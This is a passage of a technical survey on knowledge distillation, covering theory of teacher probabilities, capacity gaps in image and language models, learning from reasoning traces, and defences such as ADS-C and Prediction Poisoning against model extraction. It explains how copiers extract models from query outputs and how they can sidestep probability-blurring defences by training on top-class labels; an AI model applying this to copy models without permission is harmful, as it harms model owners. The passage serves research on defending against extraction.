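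Less variance should help most when data are scarce, because the randomness in labels averages out over many examples. Menon and colleagues confirmed this with two overlapping clouds of artificial points whose Bayes probabilities they could calculate. With few examples, students trained on those probabilities were clearly more accurate than students trained on labels, but the advantage shrank as the number of examples approached 500.

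### The bound for an imperfect teacher

A real teacher can only estimate the Bayes probabilities. Write $p^t(x)$ for its answer and $\tilde R(f)$ for the average loss computed from those answers on $N$ inputs. Menon and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb E\big[(\tilde R(f)-R(f))^2\big]\;\le\;\frac1N\,\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_k p^t_k(x)\,\ell_k(f(x))\Big]+\Big(C\;\mathbb E\,\lVert p^t(x)-p^*(x)\rVert\Big)^2$$

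where $C$ is a constant that depends on the number of classes and the largest possible loss. The left side measures how badly the teacher's answers can misjudge a student's true risk. The first term on the right comes from having a limited number of inputs, and more queries shrink it. The second comes from the teacher's distance from the truth, and more queries don't reduce it.

The proof assumes that the loss has an upper limit, which cross-entropy has only if the student's probabilities stay away from zero. It also assumes that the teacher and student use separate training samples. An extractor who queries new images meets this condition, but many distillation experiments reuse the teacher's training images. The inequality applies to a student fixed in advance, and Menon and colleagues extend it to trained students by adding a penalty for the range of functions the student could learn.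 The result is only an upper limit, so a teacher far from the Bayes probabilities may still produce a good student.

A less accurate teacher can give probabilities closer to the true ones. Suppose the true probability of "dog" for the blurred photograph is 0.7, and teacher A gives it 0.99 while teacher B gives it 0.49. Only A picks the more likely class, so A is more accurate on such photographs. But B's squared error for "dog" is $(0.49-0.7)^2=0.0441$, smaller than A's $(0.99-0.7)^2=0.0841$.

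A student that matched B exactly would also name the wrong class. B's closeness to the truth can therefore improve a student's accuracy only if the student combines B's answers across inputs. Suppose a small student can't distinguish these photographs from another kind, for which the true probability of "dog" is 0.1. The first kind makes up 60% of the total. The student has to give one answer to both, and it minimises its loss by giving the average of the teacher's probabilities:

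| Teacher | Probability of dog, first kind | Probability of dog, second kind | Student's probability | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.460 | 78% | 54% |
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.598 | 78% | 46% |
| B | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.334 | 54% | 54% |

Teacher A picks the more likely class for both kinds, so no teacher could be more accurate. But its overconfidence about the first kind leads the student to answer "dog" for everything, which is right only 46% of the time. B's student is 8 points more accurate than A's, even though B itself is 24 points less accurate than A. A larger student that can distinguish the two kinds would do better with A, since it could copy A's answers and reach 78%. In this example, the capacity gap comes from overconfidence, and it disappears when the student is strong enough or the teacher gives true probabilities.

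### Does better probability quality give better students?

The bound applies to the student's loss, and lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't explain why minimising this loss should improve the student's accuracy. The evidence that it does comes from experiments.

In the most controlled experiment, Menon and colleagues distorted the Bayes probabilities of their artificial data without changing which class was more likely. A true probability of 0.7 became about 0.95 at one extreme and about 0.50 at the other. All the resulting teachers were equally accurate, but the undistorted one produced the most accurate student, and students got worse as the distortion increased in either direction.

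The researchers also trained an 8-layer ResNet on real images from CIFAR-100, using teachers of 8 to 56 layers. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but the 14-layer teacher gave the best probability estimates on test images and produced the best student. The teachers' depth could have affected the student in other ways, but students with 14 and 20 layers followed the same general trend.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues varied only the temperature of a ResNet-32 teacher. The teacher's probabilities had the lowest squared error on test images at temperature 2, while its ResNet-14 student did best at temperature 3. The teacher's squared error was therefore a good but inexact guide to the best temperature for the student. The result also suggests that higher temperatures help partly because they can correct an overconfident teacher.

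The researchers had no true probabilities for real images, so they used the labels of test images to estimate how good a teacher's answers were. One such estimate is calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. By that measure, smoothed teachers should be excellent, because Müller and colleagues found that smoothing reduced the calibration error of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.024.

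Good calibration doesn't guarantee informative outputs, though. A teacher could give every dog photograph the same probabilities, 0.8 for dog, 0.1 for cat and 0.1 for fox, and still be well calibrated if those were the right averages. Its outputs wouldn't show which dogs look like cats and which look like foxes. The distance to the Bayes probabilities in Menon and colleagues' bound accounts for these differences because it compares the probabilities for each image. Calibration error is therefore too weak a test of a teacher, particularly if smoothing has removed the differences between images of the same class.

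### Faster learning or a better student?

The statistical theory suggests that good probabilities lead to a better student. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) argue that the benefit is faster training. They study generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, in which the teacher uses all the features of each input and the student uses only some.

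They prove that training on the teacher's probabilities and training on the labels eventually lead to the same student. In logistic regression, this is because multiplying a fitted teacher's probabilities by a feature and summing over the dataset gives the same total as doing so with the labels. The student's best parameters depend on the labels only through these totals, so the student ends up with the same parameters if the teacher's probabilities replace the labels.

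The teacher's probabilities make each training step less noisy, and this advantage grows as the labels become more random. Xie and colleagues also tested language models, using a medium-sized GPT-2 to teach a small one. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities reached a given loss in fewer steps than students that learned from the text alone, and the difference was largest for the least predictable text.

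The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about where the teacher's probabilities come from. In the finite-data result of Xie and colleagues, the teacher was trained on the same examples as the student, so its outputs contain no extra evidence. Menon and colleagues assume that the student has access to the Bayes probabilities, or to estimates of them from separate data. The second assumption usually applies to extraction, since the target may have been trained on far more data than the extractor could label. A copy trained on the target's outputs can then be better than one trained on the extractor's own labels, as well as quicker to train.

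### Choosing or training a more informative teacher

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation from Model Checkpoints*, found that a checkpoint saved in the middle of a network's training was often a better teacher than the finished network, despite much lower accuracy. A group of such checkpoints from a single training run could also teach better than a group of separately trained, finished networks.

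Cho and Hariharan's shortened training had a similar benefit, but their teachers completed a faster schedule and so weren't intermediate checkpoints in Wang and colleagues' sense.

Wang and colleagues attribute their finding partly to the information that networks lose during training. The internal features of a half-trained network can contain more information about the input than those of a fully trained one, which may keep little beyond the class. This agrees with the rise and fall in information that Müller and colleagues measured during training. But an untrained network's outputs contain almost no useful information, so Wang and colleagues select the checkpoint that keeps the most information relevant to the task.

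A teacher can also train specifically to give informative answers. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information*, do this with a measure of how much a teacher's answers reveal about an image beyond its class. If $\bar p_y$ is the teacher's average answer for images of class $y$, the conditional mutual information is

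$$I(X;\hat Y\mid Y)=\mathbb E_{x,y}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^t(x)\,\|\,\bar p_y\big)\big]$$

where $X$ is the image, $Y$ its true class and $\hat Y$ a class drawn from the teacher's probabilities. Imagine a teacher that sees two photographs of dogs. It gives the first 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat, and the second 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for fox. The average answer is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and each answer diverges from it by 0.2 bits, so the conditional mutual information is 0.2 bits. A teacher that gave the average answer to both photographs would be just as accurate and just as confident, but its conditional mutual information would be zero.

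Ye and colleagues trained teachers to increase this quantity while still predicting the labels well. Students trained with these teachers consistently did better than students trained with ordinary ones across several distillation methods, by up to 3.32%. The training objective must still include predicting the labels, because a teacher could also vary its answers in ways unrelated to the true probabilities.

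Shen and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They measured how much a teacher's probabilities vary within each class and suggest that low variation is a sign of a good teacher, because the probabilities of more accurate networks generally vary less. But part of that variation comes from mistakes, which give some images very different probabilities from the rest of their class. A single measure of variation can't show whether a teacher varies less because it makes fewer mistakes, which should improve it, or because it captures fewer real distinctions between images, which should make it worse.

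### When imitation stops helping

A student can also match its teacher closely without doing well at the task, because the teacher itself is missing something. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse this with three functions: the truth $t_0$, the teacher $t$ and the student $s$. Each outputs a number rather than class probabilities. They define the error between any two as half the average squared difference, so $E_{ts}$ is the student's imitation error and $E_{t_0s}$ its true error. The errors satisfy

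$$E_{t_0s}=E_{ts}+E_{t_0t}+\mathbb E\big[(t_0-t)(t-s)\big]$$

If the student matches the teacher perfectly, the first and last terms on the right are zero, and its true error equals the teacher's. Until then, the last term determines whether closer imitation helps. Suppose the truth for some input is 1, the teacher's answer is 0 and the student's is 0.5. The imitation error and the true error are both 0.125. If the student moves to 0.1, its imitation error falls to 0.005, but its true error rises to 0.405 because it now copies more of the teacher's mistake.

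This can happen only if the student has another source of knowledge, such as pre-training, true labels or an architecture that suits the task. Stanton and colleagues' extra synthetic images had this effect on a student that had been more accurate than its teacher.

The student in Hara and Hino's model learns only from the teacher. The truth, the teacher and the student are all small networks with one hidden layer, but the truth also depends on a hidden factor that the teacher can't represent. Hara and Hino prove that strengthening this factor doesn't change the student's training or its error in imitating the teacher, because the teacher's answers don't depend on the factor. But the student's error relative to the truth always rises, and it rises faster when the truth is more complex.

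They then solved equations for the average course of training, for truths with 2 to 12 hidden units and students with 1 to 8. Without the missing factor, the two errors were equal. When the factor was strongest, the true error exceeded the imitation error by about 0.27 for the most complex truth, and this gap was almost the same for students of every size. The imitation error itself was about 0.34 for a one-unit student and reached about 0.09 for larger students.

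Hara and Hino infer that a larger student may barely improve the true error when the teacher is at fault, but their results seem to support a weaker conclusion. If the gap between the true error and the imitation error stays constant, both fall by the same amount, so a larger student still helps until the imitation error is small. After that, only a better teacher can reduce the true error much further.

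In this simple model, the inputs are random numbers, the teacher lacks exactly one factor, and the equations ignore some of the ways a student could come to resemble its teacher. But the model's distinction also applies to real copies, and a copier needs some test inputs with true labels to find out what the teacher is missing.

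## Language-model teachers of different strength

Small language models, like small image classifiers, learn better from stronger teachers only up to a point, after which a stronger teacher produces a worse student. *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) calls this "large teacher, poor student". Researchers have separated the effects of a teacher's size and quality better for language models than for image classifiers, but mainly with teachers that reveal all their probabilities. The evidence is weaker for students that learn from written reasoning.

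### Separating size from quality

Researchers often judge a language model by its average loss in predicting the next token of unseen text, where a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.2 is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice among about nine equally likely tokens.

For *Distillation Scaling Laws*, researchers at Apple trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's full probabilities at temperature 1, on text the teacher hadn't trained on. In one set of experiments, they kept six teachers fixed and varied the students' size and amount of text. In another, they kept four students fixed and varied the teachers' size and amount of training text while holding the teachers' training compute constant. They also paired ten teachers with students of five sizes.

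A small teacher trained on a lot of text can have the same loss as a large teacher trained on less. The researchers found that such teachers produced equally good students, so a teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss. In the ImageNet experiments of Zong and colleagues, by contrast, the largest teachers produced the worst students even when accuracy was nearly constant. The language result is based on many more runs, and loss measures a teacher's probabilities more completely than accuracy does.

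### A formula for the student's loss

The researchers fitted this formula to 697 student runs:

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

Here $L_S$ is the student's loss, $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are fitted constants.

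The student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation, which is the product of three factors:

- $1/L_T^{c_0}$ grows as the teacher improves, because better teachers are harder to imitate.
- The middle factor compares the teacher with what the student could achieve alone. It is close to 1 when the teacher is much better, and close to 0 when the teacher is weak enough for the student to imitate almost perfectly.
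- The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text.

Take a student with 198 million parameters that trains on 128 billion tokens. With the published constants, ordinary training would give it a loss of 2.484, and the last factor is 3.353. For a teacher with a loss of 2.2, the other two factors are 0.134 and 0.561. The penalty is 0.134 × 0.561 × 3.353 = 0.252, so the student's loss is 2.452. The table repeats the calculation for two other teachers, and for a student that trains on only 3.96 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter:

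| Teacher's loss | Penalty, 128 billion tokens | Student's loss, 128 billion tokens | Student's loss, 3.96 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.031 | 2.531 | 2.668 |
| 2.2 | 0.252 | 2.452 | 2.584 |
| 2.0 | 0.468 | 2.468 | 2.543 |
| No teacher | – | 2.484 | 2.789 |

With 128 billion tokens, lowering the teacher's loss from 2.2 to 2.0 makes the student worse, because the penalty rises by 0.216, which is more than the teacher's loss falls. Using the weakest teacher gives a worse student than using no teacher. According to the paper's formula for ordinary training, the three teachers could be models with roughly 0.6, 2.4 and 7.9 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

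The predicted harm of 0.016 is within the formula's error, which can reach about 1%, or 0.025 at this level, so the example shows the shape of the relationship more reliably than its size. The researchers also observed the turning point directly in their trained students.

### Why a better teacher can do harm

*Distillation Scaling Laws* attributes the capacity gap, in which a better teacher can produce a worse student, to a difference in learning ability between teacher and student, which depends on training as well as size. In a small test on an artificial matching task, a student's results first improved and then worsened as its teacher became wider. The same happened when the researchers kept the teacher's width constant and trained it on more data.

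The paper also proves that a capacity gap can arise in a simple mathematical model. Suppose the truth combines two patterns, A and B, each with a strength of 1, and the student can represent only A. The squares of the strengths a teacher assigns can't add up to more than 1. A weak teacher that represents only A gives it a strength of 1, which the student copies exactly. A stronger teacher that represents both patterns has to stay within the same limit, so it gives each a strength of 0.71. The teacher's error falls from 1 to 0.41, but the student's rises from 1 to 1.04, because it now copies a strength of 0.71 for A and still can't represent B.

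In this model, the harm comes from the teacher's limited budget. A perfect teacher would give both patterns their full strength, and the student would lose nothing. This suggests that the fitted formula fails for extremely good teachers. For a teacher with a loss of 1.22, the paper's estimate of the lowest possible loss, the formula predicts that the student in the example would have a loss of 3.24, far worse than with no teacher. But such a teacher would output the Bayes probabilities, and training on those is like ordinary training with less noise.

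Overconfidence, one explanation for the gap in image classifiers, doesn't explain the results with these teachers. Their calibration errors were only 0.4% to 0.6%, and temperatures above 3 made the students worse. The teachers that did harm also had lower losses, which means their probabilities were closer to the true ones on average. They were therefore better teachers by the standard of Menon and colleagues, which shows that accurate probabilities aren't enough to produce a good student.

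The last column of the table also complicates the learning-ability explanation. A student trained on 3.96 billion tokens is a weaker learner by the paper's measure, since ordinary training would leave it with a loss of 2.789, yet it does best with the strongest of the three teachers. When text is scarce, a student apparently gains more from a better teacher's information about each token than it loses by imitating that teacher less closely. The best teacher for a weak student therefore seems to depend on whether the student is weak because it is small or because it was trained on little text.

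### Does the best teacher grow in proportion to the student?

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) found that the best teacher size grew roughly in proportion to the student's size, which gives a rule for choosing the teacher's size directly from the student's. Each student in its experiments was a pruned copy of the teacher, with some of the parameters removed, and was then trained by distillation from the full teacher. The paper extrapolates from small models to large ones.

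Pruning makes this result harder to interpret. A larger teacher has to lose a larger share of its parameters to reach a given student size, so its student may start out more damaged. This could make large teachers look worse than they are.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* treats the proportional rule as a special case that roughly holds when teachers are trained on the most efficient amount of text for their size. For students trained on 250 billion tokens, its formula gives a best teacher size of about 2.1 billion parameters for a 198-million-parameter student and about 8.6 billion for a one-billion-parameter student. The best teacher is thus about four times as large when the student is five times as large.

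The rule doesn't hold more generally. A smaller teacher trained for longer can replace a larger one with the same loss. The best teacher size also depends on how much text the student is trained on. If the 198-million-parameter student were trained on only 3.96 billion tokens, the best teacher according to the formula would have about 20 billion parameters, which is larger than any the researchers trained.

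### When a teacher is worth having

With equal compute, distillation beats ordinary training only if the student's training budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a teacher has to be trained for just one student, *Distillation Scaling Laws* finds it better to spend the whole budget on training the student directly.

The paper estimates that distillation needs about three quarters of the usual computation to bring a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4, and about half to bring a 10-billion-parameter student to a loss of 2.2. It says these figures include the computation used to train the teacher, but that contradicts its main finding, so they probably apply to a teacher that already exists.

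An extractor has an advantage because someone else has paid to train the target. But these results depend on having the target's probability for every possible next token, about 32,000 numbers at each position. Storing them for two trillion tokens would take about 260 petabytes. When the researchers kept only the 128 largest probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 1, the student's loss rose by 0.11, far more than the 0.016 gap between the two stronger teachers in the example. Adding the ordinary loss on the real text, with a weight of 30%, brought the student's loss back to within 0.01 of the result with full probabilities.

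Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet copies were almost as good when trained on only five of the thousand probabilities as when trained on all of them. Truncation does more harm with language models because many different words can reasonably come next. Training on answers truncated to 128 tokens leads the student to treat all other tokens as impossible, and training on real text corrects this.

Students that learned only the teacher's most likely token became overconfident, and training them on more text made the problem worse. The paper didn't test students that learn from text written by the teacher, which is the usual way to copy a reasoning model.

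### Learning from written reasoning

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on written solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The students were Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions.

Li and colleagues compared two pairs of teachers. The first pair differed in the length of their reasoning. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote long traces in which it tried different approaches and checked its work, while Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, wrote short ones. The second pair differed in size and consisted of Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. For each pair, the researchers kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, so every student learned from correct answers to the same problems.

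The table gives each student's average score on five mathematics tests:

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
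| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. Teacher size had a less regular effect. The 3B teacher was better for only three of the students, and one of those differences was 0.8 points.

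The evidence about length is also stronger than the evidence about size. The average gives equal weight to all five tests, but two of them, AMC and AIME, have only 40 and 30 questions. The 0.5B student's average was 3.5 points lower with the 72B teacher than with the 3B teacher, and five AMC questions account for 2.5 of those points. On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, the student scored 30.0% with the 72B teacher and 31.0% with the 3B teacher. Long traces lowered the 1.5B student's MATH score from 52.3% to 41.6%, a drop far too large to be due to chance in a test of that size.

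Other pairs of teachers had smaller effects. When Li and colleagues compared Gemma teachers with 27 and 9 billion parameters, the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen students scored 0.6 and 0.2 points lower with the larger teacher.

### Why correct text can be hard to learn from

Two correct solutions to the same problem can require very different skills. Li and colleagues give the example of an equation that both teachers solved. The 3B teacher rewrote it in a single variable and factorised a quadratic, while the 72B teacher squared both sides and got a fourth-degree equation. A student that often makes algebra mistakes would have more trouble reproducing the 72B solution. This is only one example, and large models don't always produce the harder solution.

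A strong teacher's text may also reflect knowledge that the student lacks. The teacher might try a substitution because it recognises the type of problem. If the student can't recognise that type, it learns only that such substitutions are common and may use them at random. In support of this idea, Li and colleagues found that long traces harmed a 1.5B mathematics model less than the general model of the same size, and that the mathematics model gained more from the large teacher.

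Longer traces give a student more chances to make a mistake. Li and colleagues report average lengths of 3,385 tokens with long reasoning and 576 with short, apparently for the trained students' own answers. If a student gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete 20 steps without error 82% of the time, but 120 steps only 30% of the time. Long reasoning helps if the student can notice and fix its mistakes, but a small student may learn to write "wait" without learning what to check. Li and colleagues describe a student that kept repeating its thoughts and never stopped.

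Training on unfamiliar text may also change the student's writing style instead of improving its reasoning. The loss is greatest for tokens to which the student assigns low probability, and many of these reflect style rather than a step in the argument. The tokens whose ranking changed most after training included "wait", "But" and "Let".

Li and colleagues recommend mixing long and short traces. With one part long to four parts short, the Qwen2.5-3B student scored 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short traces alone. Training on a similar mixture of solutions from the large and small teachers gave a score of 45.8. However, the training settings also differed, which may explain the improvement.

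### Comparing students with their starting scores

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, accept that the capacity gap exists but question how much it matters in practice. They mainly object that earlier studies compared students only with one another, not with their own scores before training. When they repeated Li and colleagues' experiments on the same data, most students did worse after distillation than before it, and the "better" teacher was often just the one that lowered the student's scores less.

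They also object to keeping only the problems that both teachers solved. This is a fair way to compare the quality of the two teachers' text, but it removes a practical advantage of the stronger teacher, which can correctly solve more problems and harder ones. Finally, they object that some of the students were larger than their teachers, although distillation is usually meant to produce a smaller model.

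Kajitsuka and colleagues traced part of the damage to the amount of training. The students trained on mixed data used larger batches, so they received only a tenth as many parameter updates. A 7B student trained with the same batch size on the large teacher's solutions alone did at least as well as one trained on the mixture. Too many updates may therefore have harmed the students trained with smaller batches by moving them away from what they already knew.

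For a fairer test, the researchers looked for tasks with more to learn. They started with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning puzzles, and chose the 15 tasks on which the teachers outscored the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. Each student learned from all the problems that its teacher had solved. The table averages the per-task results:

| Student | Starting score | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short traces (32B) | Long traces (QwQ) |
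|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

The starting scores cover all the problems, but the scores after distillation cover only the held-out ones, so the gains are approximate. Even so, distillation raised scores by about 11 to 35 points, while the choice of teacher within each pair changed them by at most 4.4 points. Only the smallest student did better with the 14B teacher than with the 72B one, and no student did better with short traces than with long ones.

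Results for individual tasks are more consistent with a capacity gap. The researchers looked for tasks on which the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost its lead as the students grew. Among the tasks on which distillation consistently helped, this pattern appeared in 8 of 11 when they compared teacher sizes and in 2 of 10 when they compared trace lengths. They conclude that the gap doesn't consistently dominate, though the pattern was common in the comparison of teacher sizes.

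Each task has only about 100 test problems, and most results come from a single run, so some of the eight patterns may be noise. The researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no reliable gap. But they chose those tasks because distillation had limited benefit or no gap had appeared, so the repeats can't show whether the eight patterns are real.

### More solutions or better ones?

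The 72B teacher supplied 1,928 correct solutions and the 14B teacher 1,769. When trained on all of these, the 72B teacher's students averaged 67.9 and the 14B teacher's 67.5. When Kajitsuka and colleagues limited both teachers to the 1,684 problems they had both solved, the 14B teacher's students led by 65.7 to 64.3. The 72B teacher's solutions were apparently no better as training text, and perhaps slightly worse, but there were more of them.

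The effect was clearest on a task that involves filling in the missing brackets in a sequence. The 72B teacher solved 90 of the training problems, and the 14B teacher solved 49. Their students' scores differed by an average of 18.5 points when each group learned from all of its teacher's solutions, but by 3.25 points when both groups learned from the same problems. The researchers therefore recommend the stronger teacher when two candidates differ substantially, provided that distillation helps at all.

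Training on a teacher's outputs doesn't always help the student. On an object-counting task just below the 30-point threshold, the 7B student's score fell from 82% to between 40% and 56% after training, depending on the teacher.

Both studies used the true answers to discard wrong solutions. A copier without those answers would also train on the teacher's mistakes, and a weaker teacher makes more of them. The teacher's accuracy would then matter more than it did in these experiments, and slightly more readable solutions might not make up for many wrong ones.

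### Training on the student's own outputs

If unfamiliar text is the problem, a student might learn better from text it wrote itself. The experiments of Li and colleagues include such a case, because Qwen2.5-3B was both the small teacher and one of the students. It scored 39.4 after training on its own correct solutions and 39.7 after training on solutions from a model 24 times its size. This suggests the larger model's solutions added little, though both results may be below the student's starting score.

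In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher gives its probabilities for each token. The student then gets feedback on the kinds of mistakes it makes, and doesn't have to imitate a trace it could never have produced. But the teacher has to score text it didn't write, and an extractor whose target returns only text can't get those probabilities. It would have to ask the target to correct the student's attempts instead.

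## Targets that keep their accuracy but blur their outputs

Some owners try to stop copying by changing what a copy can learn from a target's outputs while keeping the target's accuracy nearly constant. These defences also test how the information in outputs affects the quality of copies. Several have made copies much worse with little or no loss of accuracy in the target, but most work less well against a copier who adapts to them.

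### Changing the probabilities beneath a fixed label

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, describe a defence that alters an image classifier's probabilities but never its most likely class. The owner trains a proxy, a small network that stands in for the unknown copy, and measures its loss on held-out images. The owner then stores two versions of the proxy. One has its parameters moved a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this loss fastest, and the other has them moved the same distance in the opposite direction. If the worsened version gives class $k$ a probability of $p^+_k$ and the improved version gives it $p^-_k$, the class's score for an image is

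$$\Delta_k=\frac{\log p^+_k-\log p^-_k}{2\varepsilon}$$

A high score means that the worsened proxy gives the class more probability than the improved one does. Training a copy to expect that class should therefore make the copy worse. The owner adds a multiple of the score to the logarithm of the target's own probability $p_k$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$\hat p_k\;\propto\;\exp(\log p_k+\lambda\,\Delta_k)$$

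The strength $\lambda$ sets the size of the change, and a value of 0 leaves the answer as it was.

Using the same strength for every image works badly. On CIFAR-100, a strength of 0.5 changed the target's top class for 26.1% of images, which cost the target 12.2 points of accuracy and the copy only 5.9. The scores take no account of how close an image already is to a change of label. ADS-C therefore limits the strength separately for each image. Let $\text{gap}_j$ be the top class's logit minus that of a rival class $j$, and let $c_j$ be the rival's score minus the top class's score, which is how fast the rival catches up. The strength for image $x$ is

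$$\lambda(x)=\min\Big(\lambda,\;\min_{j:\,c_j>0}\frac{\text{gap}_j-m}{c_j}\Big)$$

or zero if this is negative. The reserve $m$, which Ullah and Khojasteh set to 0.05, keeps the top class slightly ahead.

The earlier photograph of a dog has logits of 6, 2 and 0. Suppose the scores are 0 for dog, 2 for cat and 8 for car. The car logit is 6 below the dog logit, which gives a limit of (6 − 0.05) / 8 = 0.744. The cat class gives a higher limit of 1.975, so the car limit applies.

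| Requested strength | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.844 | 0.042 | 0.114 |
| 1, without the limit | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 |
| 1, with the limit | 0.492 | 0.040 | 0.468 |

With the limit, "dog" remains the top class however high the owner sets $\lambda$, but the output now suggests that this dog looks much more like a car than like a cat.

Ullah and Khojasteh prove that an input's top class never changes if it is unique, so the target's accuracy stays exactly the same. The guarantee doesn't cover the order of the other classes or the target's confidence. Because of the guarantee, $\lambda$ sets only the maximum strength. On CIFAR-100, the average strength applied was 0.44 when the owner requested 0.5, but only about 1.0 for a request of 2.

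### Copies that would have done better with labels

The copier in these experiments had the target's training images but not their labels. It sent each image to the target once and trained a smaller ResNet on the outputs. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's accuracy, with or without ADS-C | 71.23% | 92.70% | 80.07% |
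| Copy's accuracy, original probabilities | 47.34% | 81.44% | 47.84% |
| Copy's accuracy, strength 1 | 37.16% | 64.74% | 45.19% |
| Copy's accuracy, strength 3 | 29.95% | 51.80% | 34.51% |
| Copy's accuracy, labels only | 47.01% | 81.55% | – |
| **Fidelity, original probabilities** | 49% | 83% | – |
| **Fidelity, strength 3** | 31% | 52% | – |

Altering the target's probabilities without changing its accuracy lowered the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy by nearly 30 points and its fidelity by 31 points. Most of the drop in fidelity follows from the drop in accuracy, because a copy with 51.8% accuracy can agree with a target with 92.7% accuracy on at most 59.1% of images.

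The labels-only row shows, however, that a copier who ignored the probabilities did as well as one who trained on the original ones, and much better than one who trained on the altered ones. The original probabilities added almost nothing here, probably because the queries were the target's own training images, as in Shafran and colleagues' experiments.

But this comparison understates what a skilled copier could lose. When the CIFAR-100 target returned its probabilities at temperature 4, without any other change, the copy's accuracy rose by 4.7 points. A copier can apply the same temperature to precise probabilities, so the real advantage of precise probabilities over labels was about 5 points. On CIFAR-10, the same temperature lowered the copy's accuracy by 1 point. Making a target's answers less confident can therefore help a copier if the small probabilities contain useful information.

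### The hard-label limit

If a defence never changes the top class, a copier can discard the probabilities and train on the target's top-class labels. Suppose a copy would reach 85% accuracy with these labels and 88% with the original probabilities. The copier can still reach 85% however misleading the altered probabilities are, so the defence can remove at most the 3 points that the original probabilities add. The copier can also find out whether the altered probabilities are making its copy worse without having true labels. It can train one copy on the probabilities and another on the target's labels, then check which agrees more often with the target's labels for new images.

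The size of this advantage depends mainly on the queries, as the earlier comparisons of labels and probabilities showed. ADS-C should therefore be most useful against copiers who send noise or unrelated photographs, but Ullah and Khojasteh didn't test it against them.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, had already run into the limit with an earlier defence. Their method tries to turn each of the copier's training steps in the wrong direction. If the rows of a matrix $G$ say how the copy's parameters should change to make each class more likely, then training on probabilities $y$ moves the parameters in the direction $G^{\top}y$. The owner looks for altered probabilities $\tilde y$ that solve

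$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\left\lVert\frac{G^{\top}\tilde y}{\lVert G^{\top}\tilde y\rVert}-\frac{G^{\top}y}{\lVert G^{\top}y\rVert}\right\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\tilde y-y\rVert_1\le\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the total change to the answer. The owner can't see the copy, so a network with random parameters supplies $G$. To find a solution, the owner tries putting all the probability on each class in turn, picks the class that turns the step furthest, and mixes it into the true answer. A later paper, *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), calls this search a heuristic and offers a provably optimal algorithm for a closely related objective.

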